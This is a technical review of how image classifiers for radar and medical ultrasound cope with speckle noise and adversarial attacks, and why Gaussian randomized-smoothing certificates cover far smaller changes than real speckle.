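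With one synthetic view, accuracy on clean images was 85.1%, below the undefended 90.0%. Voting raised it to 92.4% with five views and 94.7% with ten. If the errors in different views were independent, a majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. The shortfall means that errors tend to occur together, either because some vehicles are hard to recognize from every angle or because the generator produces the wrong vehicle in every view. Each view also requires a run of the diffusion model, a step Gaussian smoothing doesn't need. The generator needs the viewing angles of the input image, which the MSTAR files record. In the field, the radar's own position is known, but the system would have to estimate which way the vehicle is facing.

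Reflectors on the vehicle were harder to remove than pixel attacks. With ten views, accuracy was 90.9% for one reflector, 88.0% for two and 85.6% for three. The generator may reproduce a convincing reflector in the new views as if it were part of the vehicle.

In all these tests the attacker targeted only the classifier. With ten views, accuracy under the pixel attacks stayed at 94% to 96% at every budget, about the same as on clean images. This suggests that the attacks hardly affected the generator, as one would expect, since they weren't designed to. An attacker who knew the whole system could look for a change that makes the generator draw the wrong vehicle from every angle. Brignac and colleagues leave such attacks, and the robustness of the generator, to future work. Several defences for photographs looked just as strong until someone designed an attack for them, so the 94% is best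 read as accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

Semantic smoothing also provides no certificate. Gaussian smoothing can provide one because the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images has a simple formula. A proof for semantic smoothing would have to bound how much the generator's output changes when its input changes slightly, and Brignac and colleagues derive no such bound. The Gaussian version could not have certified these images against the tested attacks either. A change of 0.001 in every pixel of a 128 by 128 image has an ℓ2 norm of 0.128, which is 64 times the σ they used. Certified radii reach only a few times σ.

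## Medical ultrasound under speckle and under attack

Ultrasound images contain speckle, as radar images do, but a hospital has less reason than an army to expect deliberate attacks. A medical network is more likely to receive images made with an unfamiliar scanner, by a different operator or with badly chosen settings. A missed cancer is also usually worse than a false alarm. Researchers have tested these networks with both random noise and attacks, mostly by altering images after the scanner had produced them.

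### An early comparison on brain scans

*Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to use attacks to measure the robustness of medical networks. Its segmentation test used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, not ultrasound. A segmentation network outlines structures by giving every pixel a label. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

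One study compared three networks on clean scans, scans with Rician noise, and attacked scans. Rician noise arises in MRI because the scanner records a complex signal with Gaussian noise in its real and imaginary parts, then displays the signal's magnitude.

| Network | Clean | Rician noise | Attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
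| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

Paschali and colleagues concluded that adversarial changes do not behave like noise. DenseNet's results fit that conclusion well, since its score fell by 0.01 under noise and 0.19 under attack. U-Net's score fell four times as much under attack as under noise. But SegNet's score fell by 0.25 under noise, two thirds of its drop under attack, so not every network tolerated the noise.

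The attack average also combines goals of very different difficulty. DenseNet's Dice fell to between 0.42 and 0.60 when the attacker tried to make the network label everything as background, but stayed between 0.79 and 0.82 when the attacker tried only to enlarge one structure. The dataset was also small, with 27 brain volumes, of which about five were for testing.

For a fair comparison, the noise was matched to the attacks by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. Both the noisy and the attacked images scored 0.97 to 0.99. Changes with equal SSIM can have different ℓ2 norms, so the test doesn't directly measure the √d gap between random and adversarial changes.

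The result also provides little evidence about speckle, because Rician noise in bright tissue is close to additive Gaussian noise of constant strength, while speckle in the echo signal grows with brightness.

### Breast classifiers and missed cancers

In 2023, researchers trained nine networks on 8,617 breast ultrasound images from a hospital in Ningbo, China. Three networks classified lesions as benign or malignant, three outlined them and three located them. The researchers cited speckle as a reason for the work, but much of the evidence concerns Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They also tested gamma-distributed speckle.

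Under the first two kinds of noise, the accuracy of the worst classifier, a ResNet, fell by about 40%. Under speckle, the accuracy of the ResNet and a DenseNet hardly changed. The researchers suggested that networks may cope better with speckle because it is multiplicative, but the noise levels were not comparable. The level for salt-and-pepper noise was the share of pixels replaced. For the other two kinds it was a standard deviation, which in the case of speckle was that of a factor multiplying the pixel.

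At a noise level of 0.2, the root-mean-square change in a fairly dark pixel with value 0.25 is 0.25 for salt-and-pepper noise, 0.20 for Gaussian noise and only 0.05 for speckle. Speckle of that strength is what remains after averaging 25 looks. The experiment therefore shows that these networks can fail badly under some kinds of noise, but not that they tolerate speckle. Training on noisy images kept segmentation accuracy almost constant as the noise grew, but it did not fix Faster R-CNN, a detector whose score fell almost to zero under slight noise.

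Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for cancer detection. BUSI, a widely used public set of breast ultrasound images, contains 780 scans, 210 of them malignant. A classifier that missed every cancer but labelled all the other scans correctly would still be 73% accurate. Malignant recall is the share of malignant cases that a classifier labels as malignant, so one minus recall is the rate of missed cancers.

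A 2026 experiment on BUSI compared a small network built for the task with Inception V3, a larger network pretrained on other images. On clean images, the small network was 72% accurate and found 49% of the malignant cases. Inception V3 was about 91% accurate and found 83%. The researchers then added Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise at three levels. Poisson noise, called shot noise in the photograph benchmarks, grows with brightness, but more slowly than speckle does.

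At the highest noise level, the small network lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, and Inception V3 lost about 32 under Poisson noise. Speckle reduced accuracy less, but severe speckle still lowered malignant recall. As noise increased, Inception V3 classified more cancers as benign. The small network sometimes detected more cancers under severe Gaussian or Poisson noise, but only because it classified more lesions as malignant overall, including benign ones.

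Training on the type and level of noise used in the test raised the small network's accuracy under severe Gaussian noise from about 46% to 72%. Yet malignant recall fell for both networks in that condition. One plausible reason is that heavy noise hides the evidence, and a network trained to minimise total errors then does best by choosing the more common label, which in BUSI is benign. A developer could counter this by giving missed cancers more weight in training, but this would cause more false alarms.

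The experiment has a serious flaw. BUSI supplies a mask for each scan, a black-and-white image that marks the lesion, and the researchers used the masks as additional images to classify. They did not keep each scan and its mask together when they split the data, so a network could train on one and be tested on the other. Noise added to a mask also doesn't resemble anything a scanner produces. The trade-off between accuracy and recall is believable, but the exact percentages may not hold for scans alone.

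Developers of new ultrasound networks often report much smaller losses, partly because their tests are mild. *FSS-Net* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of only 0.2% in Dice score for a network that outlines the carotid artery, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.28 decibels. If that is a ratio of powers, the noise has 11% of the signal's amplitude, about the strength of speckle averaged over 85 looks. *A synergistic framework integrating global context and structural features* presents a breast-lesion detector and evaluates it in tests that included blur, Gaussian noise and speckle. The largest reported drop in mean average precision, a standard detection score, was 1.47%, under blur.

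### The US-JEPA stress test

Radhachandran and colleagues use a more demanding stress test, in which the speckle has grain. Many image models learn from unlabelled data by filling in hidden pixels, which on ultrasound rewards them for reproducing random speckle. US-JEPA instead predicts the features that URFM, an earlier ultrasound model, computes for the hidden region. URFM stays fixed during training. A variant, USrc-JEPA, learns only from the part of the frame that contains ultrasound, leaving out black borders and text.

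Each model was frozen, and a linear classifier was trained on its features using clean images from eight diagnostic or recognition tasks. The test images were then corrupted at three levels of severity. The metric is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) and recall (the share of that class's images that are correctly identified). Macro F1 gives rare classes equal weight but can still hide missed cancers, because a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.6 gives the same F1 as the reverse.

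The most striking speckle result comes from Butterfly, a dataset whose images the classifier must sort into nine organs or heart views. The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, except in the speckle column. It also includes blur results for Butterfly and for POCUS, a set of lung scans.

| Model | Butterfly, clean | Butterfly, reported drop under severe speckle | Butterfly, severe blur | POCUS, clean | POCUS, severe blur |
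|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-JEPA | 90.8 | 0.6% | 80.8 | 93.1 | 69.5 |
| USrc-JEPA | 91.5 | 9.8% | 70.9 | 92.5 | 78.4 |
| USFM | 92.4 | 25% | 59.8 | 85.7 | 77.8 |
| URFM | 92.7 | 44.1% | 17.8 | 92.1 | 41.8 |

The drops under speckle could be relative losses or percentage points, but the difference is small. URFM's score falls to about 52 if they are relative losses and about 49 if they are percentage points, and the models rank in the same order either way. All four models scored within two points of one another on clean images, so their clean scores did not predict the gap under speckle.

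Under the strongest speckle, US-JEPA matched or beat both earlier models on all eight tasks, and USrc-JEPA did so on six. Their advantage was less consistent under other corruptions. On POCUS, severe blur lowered USFM's score by 8 points, US-JEPA's by 24 and USrc-JEPA's by 14, and USFM ended up well above US-JEPA. On GBCU, a set of gallbladder scans, the strongest loss of contrast reduced URFM's score by 6.2% and those of the two new models by 47%.

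That weakness to reduced contrast may be easy to avoid. The corruption moves every pixel towards the median brightness m, replacing I with m + α(I − m), where α is 0.3 at the highest severity. Radhachandran and colleagues stretched each pretraining image so that its 2nd and 98th percentiles of brightness filled the whole range. Because the corruption is linear, applying the same stretch afterwards would reverse it almost exactly within the scanned area, with small errors from rounding. A clinic that normalised its images this way would avoid this weakness but could still encounter nonlinear changes in contrast.

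The severity scale for speckle is harder to interpret, because its stated noise levels apply before the smoothing that creates the grain. If the smoothing were a plain average over squares 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, with no correction afterwards, the final standard deviations would be about 0.12, 0.14 and 0.15. The three levels would then differ mainly in grain size, and even the highest would be far milder than single-look speckle.

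Radhachandran and colleagues attribute the robustness to the training objective, which rewards a model for learning structure instead of pixel detail. However, they also trained both new models on images with blur, artificial speckle and altered contrast, the same three corruptions used in the stress test. On photographs, Rusak and colleagues obtained large gains in robustness from noise training alone. A fair test of the objective would require training a rival model on the same altered images. Radhachandran and colleagues retrained three rivals on their own collection of scans, but in the stress test they compared the new models only with the original USFM and URFM. The augmentation is therefore at least as good an explanation for the advantage under speckle.

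The small number of patients is another limit. Butterfly has 41,076 images but only 31 patients, and the test set, with 16% of the images, probably covers about five of them. The largest speckle gap between USrc-JEPA and USFM, 34.4%, was on fatty liver disease, where the 110 test images come from about 11 patients. The five repeated runs change the linear classifier's random initialization but not the patients, so their small spread doesn't measure how the result would vary with a different group of patients.

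Later comparisons may not use the same data. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026), a newer collection of ultrasound tests, leaves out Butterfly and POCUS because of possible licensing problems, and BUSI because other researchers had raised concerns about its quality.

### Attacks shaped like speckle

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (February 2026) tested attacks designed for ultrasound. They trained a U-Net to outline thyroid nodules, using video clips of 192 nodules from 167 patients, and attacked one image from each of 31 test nodules. The attacker could not see the network's weights or gradients but could submit up to 500 altered images per clip and see the outlines the network returned.

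The speckle attack multiplies the image by Rayleigh-distributed noise, smoothed to give it grain, with the strongest effect in a band near the edge of the predicted outline. The strength, position and width of the band vary at random between attempts. The frequency attack uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, and randomly shifts the phases of waves in a band of middle frequencies, where much of the tissue texture lies.

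Dietrich and McShannon then tried three defences that need no retraining:

- Randomized preprocessing rescales and blurs the image five times at random and averages the predictions.
- Denoising applies a fixed Gaussian blur and a median filter.
- The ensemble makes five copies with random shifts, blur, noise and brightness, and gives more weight to predictions that agree with the majority.

| | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
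|---|---|---|
| Dice before the attack | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Dice after the attack | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| SSIM with the original | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| ℓ2 norm of the change | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| ℓ∞ norm of the change | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Dice gained by randomized preprocessing | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Dice gained by denoising | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Dice gained by the ensemble | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The speckle attack did more than twice as much damage. It changed the image more in both norms, but less by SSIM. Matching disturbances by SSIM, as Paschali and colleagues did, could therefore treat two as equal when one has a considerably larger norm. The speckle attack changed pixels by up to 0.27, or about 69 grey levels, which is more than eight times the common ℓ∞ budget for photographs. A standard norm-bounded test would exclude this attack, even though the image still looks much like an ordinary scan.

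The attack is also partly random, so its results fall between the average case and the worst case. The attacker searches several hundred random patterns for the most harmful one but does not calculate the best change for each pixel. If 1% of random patterns did serious damage, 500 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. A model could therefore score a Dice of 0.47 after such a search and still do well on a typical random pattern. Testing one random pattern per image, at the same strength and position, would separate the harm done by the speckle from the harm done by the search.

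The search looked for the lowest overlap with a radiologist's outline, which an attacker who could only query the network would not have. Such an attacker could instead use the network's own outline of the clean image, probably with somewhat less success.

All three defences improved the Dice score under the speckle attack by a statistically significant amount, but even denoising recovered only about 36% of the loss. The coarse grain of the attack's noise helps to explain this. The attack smooths its noise with a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, while denoising blurs the image with a 1-pixel kernel and then applies a median filter. By calculation, the blur alone would reduce noise that is independent between pixels to 28% of its strength, but the attack's noise only to 83%.

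No defence produced a significant gain against the frequency attack, but 31 images are too few to show that none of them helps. The 95% confidence interval for randomized preprocessing runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07, and a gain of 0.07 would undo most of the damage. There is still good reason to expect little benefit, because the blur hardly affects waves at the low end of the attacked range and can't return a shifted wave to its original position.

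Under the frequency attack, denoising raised recall (the share of the true nodule inside the predicted outline) from 0.68 to 0.75. But on clean images it also raised recall, from 0.76 to 0.81, and lowered precision from 0.81 to 0.76. Most of the apparent recovery therefore seems to come from marking more pixels as nodule, whether or not the image was attacked.

Dietrich and McShannon describe the defences' effect on clean images as negligible, which is true of the Dice score. But denoising raised the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the two outlines are near their worst points, from 32.9 to 40.8 pixels. For a doctor measuring the width of a nodule, an error at the edge could matter more than the average overlap.

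As in the radar tests, the attacker never adapted to a defence. The attacker could easily account for fixed denoising by submitting images to the whole system, including the denoiser, during the search.

### Synthetic speckle and a change of scanner

Adding synthetic speckle to a finished ultrasound image is only a limited test of whether a network will work on a hospital's own equipment. After log compression, real speckle is about equally strong in dark and bright tissue, but multiplicative noise applied afterwards is stronger in bright tissue. A noise factor with a standard deviation of 0.2 changes a pixel of value 200 by about 40 grey levels, but a pixel of value 30 by only about 6. Many breast tumours appear darker than the tissue around them, so the added noise roughens the surrounding tissue but leaves the inside of the tumour almost unchanged.

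Changing the settings also alters several properties at once. On a 60-decibel display with 256 grey levels, raising the gain by 6 decibels adds about 25 levels to every pixel that isn't already black or white. Widening the display range to 80 decibels lowers the contrast between tissues by a quarter and reduces the standard deviation of fully developed speckle from about 24 levels to 18. The image may then be harder to read even though its speckle is weaker. A higher sound frequency usually gives finer grain but penetrates less deeply, which leaves more electronic noise in the lower part of the image.

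Speckle also varies between scans made for the same purpose. Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Boundary-Enhanced Generative Learning for Ultrasound Speckle Reduction*, attribute this to acquisition settings, imaging depth and tissue. They warn that a despeckling network trained at one noise level may not work well at another. Applying a single noise strength to a whole image leaves out the variation with depth and tissue.

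Tests on real changes of dataset are less encouraging than many of the synthetic tests. Mes, Wijkhuizen and colleagues, in *Training Set Diversity*, report that most breast-ultrasound classifiers perform significantly worse on images from outside their training data, which suggests that they have learned features specific to one dataset. Wang (2026), in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, measured this kind of performance across public collections of breast scans, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, and chance is 0.5.

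A vision transformer given whole images reached a mean AUROC of 0.666 on outside datasets. When Wang gave it just the region around the lesion, the mean rose to 0.805. Cropping does not remove speckle or change the scanner, so speckle inside the lesion cannot explain most of that difference. The network may have relied on surrounding tissue, borders or markings that differ between hospitals, or the crop may have helped by showing the lesion at a larger and more consistent size. The cropped test assumes someone has already found the lesion.

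Comparing datasets does not isolate the effect of the scanner, because the patients, the mix of tumours and the way doctors assign labels also differ. Researchers could separate these causes by storing the raw echoes from each examination and processing them with several gains, display ranges and filters. Because every version would show the same patient with the same diagnosis, any change in the prediction would come from the processing. Testing a different probe would require a second scan of the same patient, ideally during the same visit.

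## A Gaussian smoothing certificate applied to speckle

A certificate covers a whole set of inputs, while tests with attacks and simulated noise cover only the inputs tried. A proof that held for speckle would therefore be stronger evidence than any of the measurements so far. Randomized smoothing, the most widely used source of certificates for large image classifiers, adds random noise as a tool in the proof. The changes that the proof covers are far smaller than this noise, so adding noise does not by itself make the method well suited to speckle.

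### From noisy copies to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to copies of the image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel. Nobody can compute that label exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by sampling:

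1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Calculate from this count a lower confidence bound p on the true probability of the label. The chance that p is too high is at most 0.1%.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

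The second step needs new copies because the label was chosen for how often the model predicted it on the first 100, so reusing those copies would bias the estimate of its probability upward.

If σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, p is about 98.9% and R is about 0.57. A change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.57 then cannot alter the smoothed classifier's label for the image.

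Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, p is only 99.993% and R is 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the maximum is 3.2σ. A larger radius therefore requires stronger noise, which makes the base classifier less accurate.

### Why the radius holds

If an attacker changes the image x by δ, the Gaussian distribution of the noisy copies keeps its shape but is centred on x + δ. The smoothed classifier keeps its label if the base classifier still gives that label to more than half of these copies.

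The proof uses only p to describe the base classifier, so it must hold for the worst classifier with that p. Such a classifier can err on a share 1 − p of the noisy copies of x, and its errors do the most harm where copies of the changed image are most common relative to copies of the original. For two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, the ratio of the densities depends only on the position along δ, so the worst errors fill the whole region beyond a plane perpendicular to δ.

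That plane lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the centre towards it by ‖δ‖₂ lowers the probability of the label from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to predict the distance to a network's nearest error, which required a nearly flat decision boundary. For the smoothed classifier, the expression gives a guaranteed minimum distance whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundary, because a flat boundary is the worst case. The earlier linear classifier with 10,000 pixels had a 1% error rate at σ = 0.43, which gives R = 1, exactly the distance to its boundary.

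Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius R cannot be improved without more information. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has the same label probabilities around x but produces a smoothed classifier that fails. The set that Gaussian smoothing certifies is therefore exactly an ℓ2 ball, and extending it to include speckle would require facts about the network beyond the label counts.

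The certificate is also probabilistic, so it can be false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic certificates, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses. Lowering that rate requires more samples, and smoothing already needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. For speckle, though, the size of the ball is a much greater obstacle than a 0.1% risk of a false certificate.

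### ImageNet results from 2019 to 2026

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 127/255, using σ = 0.25. The same smoothed classifier was 67% accurate without an attack. A change of that norm could shift one pixel value by 127 grey levels, or 1,000 values by about four levels each. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

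Their base classifier had to be trained on noisy images because ordinary networks classify them poorly. Later systems instead put a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier. The certificate remains valid because the proof holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a single step of a diffusion model as the denoiser.

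Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved this system in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* by training the classifier on images that contain the denoiser's errors. The denoiser estimates the noise and subtracts it, so any error in the estimate stays in the image. They use a gradient step to find noise that leaves an especially misleading image after denoising, then train the classifier to label that image correctly.

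Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, study how to choose the noise level σ. With the diffusion denoiser and σ = 0.5, they certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2.0. With σ = 1.0, they certified 47.8% and 24.0% at the same radii. Their method uses a second smoothed classifier to pick a noise level for each image and to certify that the choice stays the same for nearby images.

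The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. For methods that use one σ for all images, each entry is for the σ that gave the highest accuracy at that radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser, pretrained classifier (tested by Sun and colleagues) | 64.4 | 52.4 | 24.0 |
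| Noise level chosen for each image (Sun and colleagues) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (tested by Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 68 | 59 | 39 |
| Training on the denoiser's mistakes (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74 | 64 | 40 |

The 74% is the best of these 2025 and 2026 results at radius 0.5, but Hedayatnia and colleagues measured it on only 100 ImageNet images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, and their lead over ordinary fine-tuning is six images.

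It may not be a record either, because their ImageNet comparison leaves out DensePure, a diffusion method from 2022. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists DensePure at 67.0% against 54.3% for the Carlini system at one perturbation size, and 42.2% against 29.5% at another. The new method in that paper certified fewer ImageNet images (45.7% and 31.1%) than DensePure, which took about 13 times as long.

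### When a certificate covers another kind of change

A certificate for a set A of changes covers all of another set B only if B lies inside A. If B lies partly outside A, the guarantee applies only to the changes in both sets.

Random noise usually has no maximum size, so no ball contains every draw, and the certificate's usefulness depends on how likely a draw is to fall inside the certified ball. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) note in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* that optimising for a known probability distribution is generally less conservative than optimising for the worst case. A Gaussian smoothing certificate is a worst-case guarantee, even though the method uses random noise to produce it.

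The inclusion rule also converts an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one. If each of an image's d values changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 change is at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers an ℓ∞ budget of r/√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. The radius 0.498 therefore covers an ℓ∞ change of 0.0013, or a third of a grey level. The common attack budget of eight grey levels is 24 times as large.

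An ℓ∞ certificate for eight grey levels covers an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r also covers every change with an ℓ1 norm up to r, because the ℓ1 norm is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, looked for a guarantee that would cover all these norms at useful sizes. They chose ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls so that none contained another. On ordinarily trained networks, no successful ℓ1 attack lay inside the ℓ∞ ball, and no successful ℓ∞ attack lay inside the ℓ1 ball. A defence covering only the ℓ1 or only the ℓ∞ ball would therefore have missed all the attacks found with the other norm.

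Their solution uses the geometry of networks with ReLU units, which are linear, apart from a constant, within small regions of the image space. Inside such a region, the boundary between two labels is flat. If a flat boundary misses both the ℓ1 ball and the ℓ∞ ball, it must also miss every point on a straight line between them. The certificate then extends to the convex hull of the two balls, which contains a much larger ℓ2 ball than either one. Its radius is approximately

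√(ε₁ · ε∞),

where ε₁ and ε∞ are the radii of the two original balls. For their MNIST setting, with ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, this gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.316. Without the flat boundary, the two balls together guarantee only 0.105. A similar formula gives the radius for every other norm with p above 1, and none of these radii shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

To make the result useful, Croce and Hein trained the network to keep both its decision boundaries and the edges of its linear regions away from the training images. They certified 79.2% of 1,000 MNIST images against the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls together. On CIFAR-10, they certified 35.4%, with a clean accuracy of 53.0%. A network adversarially trained against all three norms resisted their attacks on 42.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. They could certify none of those images, though some may well be safe.

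A guarantee for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 still covers only small changes, so it does not cover speckle. The CIFAR-10 radii were 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and two grey levels for ℓ∞. Independent single-look speckle on a uniform grey CIFAR-10 image exceeds these radii by calculated factors of about 570, 280 and 490, respectively.

### Speckle compared with the certified radius

The speckle figures here are calculations from the multiplicative model, not published measurements. They assume an image with 150,528 values, a root-mean-square value of 0.5 and no clipping. The norm of the image is then 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. Single-look speckle has about the same norm as the image, which is about 390 times the certified radius of 0.498.

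| Disturbance | ℓ2 norm | Multiple of the radius 0.498 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight grey levels in every value | 12 | 24 |
| Speckle, 100 looks | 19 | 39 |
| Speckle, 16 looks | 48 | 97 |
| Speckle, 4 looks | 97 | 195 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.25 | 97 | 195 |
| Speckle, single look | 194 | 390 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 194 | 390 |

The norm of speckle falls as 1/√L, so a radar would have to average about 150,000 looks before its speckle typically fitted inside the ball. At radius 3.0, where Hedayatnia and colleagues still certified 29% of images, it would need about 4,200 looks. Both numbers are far more than is practical to average.

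Stronger smoothing noise cannot raise the certified radius to the norm of the speckle. If the smoothing noise is as strong as the speckle, the speckle has norm σ√d, while the radius certified with 100,000 samples is at most 3.8σ. The speckle's norm is then at least √d/3.8 times the certified radius, or about 100 times for this image, even if the base classifier never makes a mistake. More samples hardly help, because the radius grows so slowly with their number.

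The Gaussian rows of the table show why a disturbance outside the ball may still be harmless. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 only works if the base classifier usually gives the right label under noise of norm 194. At this σ, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the correct label on at least 84% of noisy copies, and certifying a radius of 1.5 requires at least 99.87%. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 56% of their ImageNet images at radius 1.5. For those images, the denoiser and classifier almost always gave the right label under Gaussian noise about 390 times as large as the 0.498 radius.

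But the certificate does not cover changes of norm 194, because an attacker could choose one that turns the photograph into a picture of a different object. Gaussian noise of that norm almost never does this.

Speckle with the same norm as the Gaussian noise could be equally harmless or much worse, so the lack of a certificate for speckle is not evidence that a classifier will fail. For the earlier linear classifier, coarser grain alone raised the error rate under four-look speckle from about 0.003% to 21%. The certified radius and the speckle norm were the same in both cases, so neither predicts whether the classifier fails.

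The good results under Gaussian noise don't show that the method works on speckle. The diffusion denoiser uses a processing step matched to one known σ for the whole image. Speckle varies in strength with brightness, so a denoiser set for an average strength would probably remove too little noise in some places and too much in others. Measuring how much this hurts performance requires a test with realistic speckle.

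### Smoothing after a logarithm

A more direct approach is to smooth with speckle itself, multiplying each copy of the image by random factors. Cohen and colleagues' proof does not cover this because it compares two noise distributions that differ only in their centres, whereas changing a pixel's brightness also changes the strength of multiplicative noise at that pixel. Sun and colleagues allow the noise level to depend on the image, but only if it stays constant throughout the certified ball. Noise proportional to each pixel's value does not meet this condition, since any change to a pixel changes its noise level.

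Taking the logarithm of the image first removes the difficulty, because speckle becomes additive with the same strength everywhere. Gaussian noise added to the log image satisfies the conditions of the proof, and is equivalent to multiplying the original intensities by random positive factors. The certified ball then limits relative changes, so doubling the intensity of a dark pixel uses as much of the radius as doubling that of a bright one.

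The certified ball is still too small to cover the speckle. In the same speckle model, the natural logarithm of single-look intensity has a standard deviation of 1.28 at each pixel due to speckle. Over a radar image of 128 by 128 pixels, this gives a norm of about 164 around the mean (1.28 × √16,384), some 330 times a certified radius of 0.5. In practice the classifier never receives the clean scene, so what matters is whether its label would stay the same for a second image of the same scene with new speckle. Two such images differ by a norm of about 232.

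That difference would fit inside a radius of 0.5 only if each image averaged about 131,000 looks. Smoothing with noise as strong as single-look speckle (σ = 1.28) would raise the largest certifiable radius to about 4.9, but each image would still need almost 1,400 looks.

The certificate does no better against a gain change shared by all pixels, although such a change leaves every contrast in the log image intact. Multiplying all intensities by c adds log c to every pixel, which is a change of norm 128·|log c|. The radius 0.5 therefore covers a gain change of only 0.4%, or 0.017 decibels. The proof allows all 16,384 pixels to change independently, although a gain error shifts them all by the same amount. Smoothing over the gain instead of over the pixels avoids most of this unnecessary generality.

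The numerical size of speckle in a log image also depends on the image's units. The mapping that Kim and colleagues use for SAR compresses amplitudes to a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the same speckle numerically smaller. The table compares three ways of storing the same 128 by 128 image. The linear version has a root-mean-square value of 0.5. The figures for Kim and colleagues' mapping exclude the darkest areas.

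| What the pixels hold | Norm of single-look speckle | Multiple of radius 0.5 | Change in intensity gain covered by radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 64 | 128 | 0.8% |
| Natural logarithm of intensity | 164 | 330 | 0.4% |
| Logarithm of amplitude, scaled from 0 to 1 | 12 | 24 | 5.5% |

The last row looks best only because the scale is compressed. To reach a radius of 0.5 in that row with 100,000 samples, a developer would need σ of at least 0.13, which is stronger than the speckle's 0.09. When the smoothing noise and the speckle are equally strong, the speckle is about 34 times the largest possible radius in all three rows.

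A certificate can transfer between a linear image and its log image only if the inclusion rule holds. Suppose all intensities lie between 0 and 1 and a classifier has an ℓ2 certificate of 0.498 for linear changes. Any change to the natural logarithm of the image with an ℓ2 norm below 0.404 then stays inside the linear ball, so the certificate covers it. A certificate for log changes does not transfer to linear changes, because a small linear change can turn a dark pixel completely black, which sends its logarithm to minus infinity and outside any log ball.

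### The place where the noise enters

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence in sound recordings. Audio systems often convert the waveform into a log-mel image, which shows the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band over time. The paper compares adding the smoothing noise to the waveform with adding it to the log-mel image. Both give valid certificates, but for different sets of changes. The conversion is nonlinear and loses information, so a ball of log-mel images does not correspond to a ball of waveforms.

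On environmental sounds at σ = 0.02, log-mel smoothing gave 68.42% of clips a correct label with a nonzero certified radius, compared with 65.53% for waveform smoothing. On spoken keywords, log-mel smoothing had the lower figure, 91.59% compared with 92.10%. The log-mel certificate covers changes to the features rather than the waveform, so its higher figure on environmental sounds does not show that the log-mel system resists microphone noise better.

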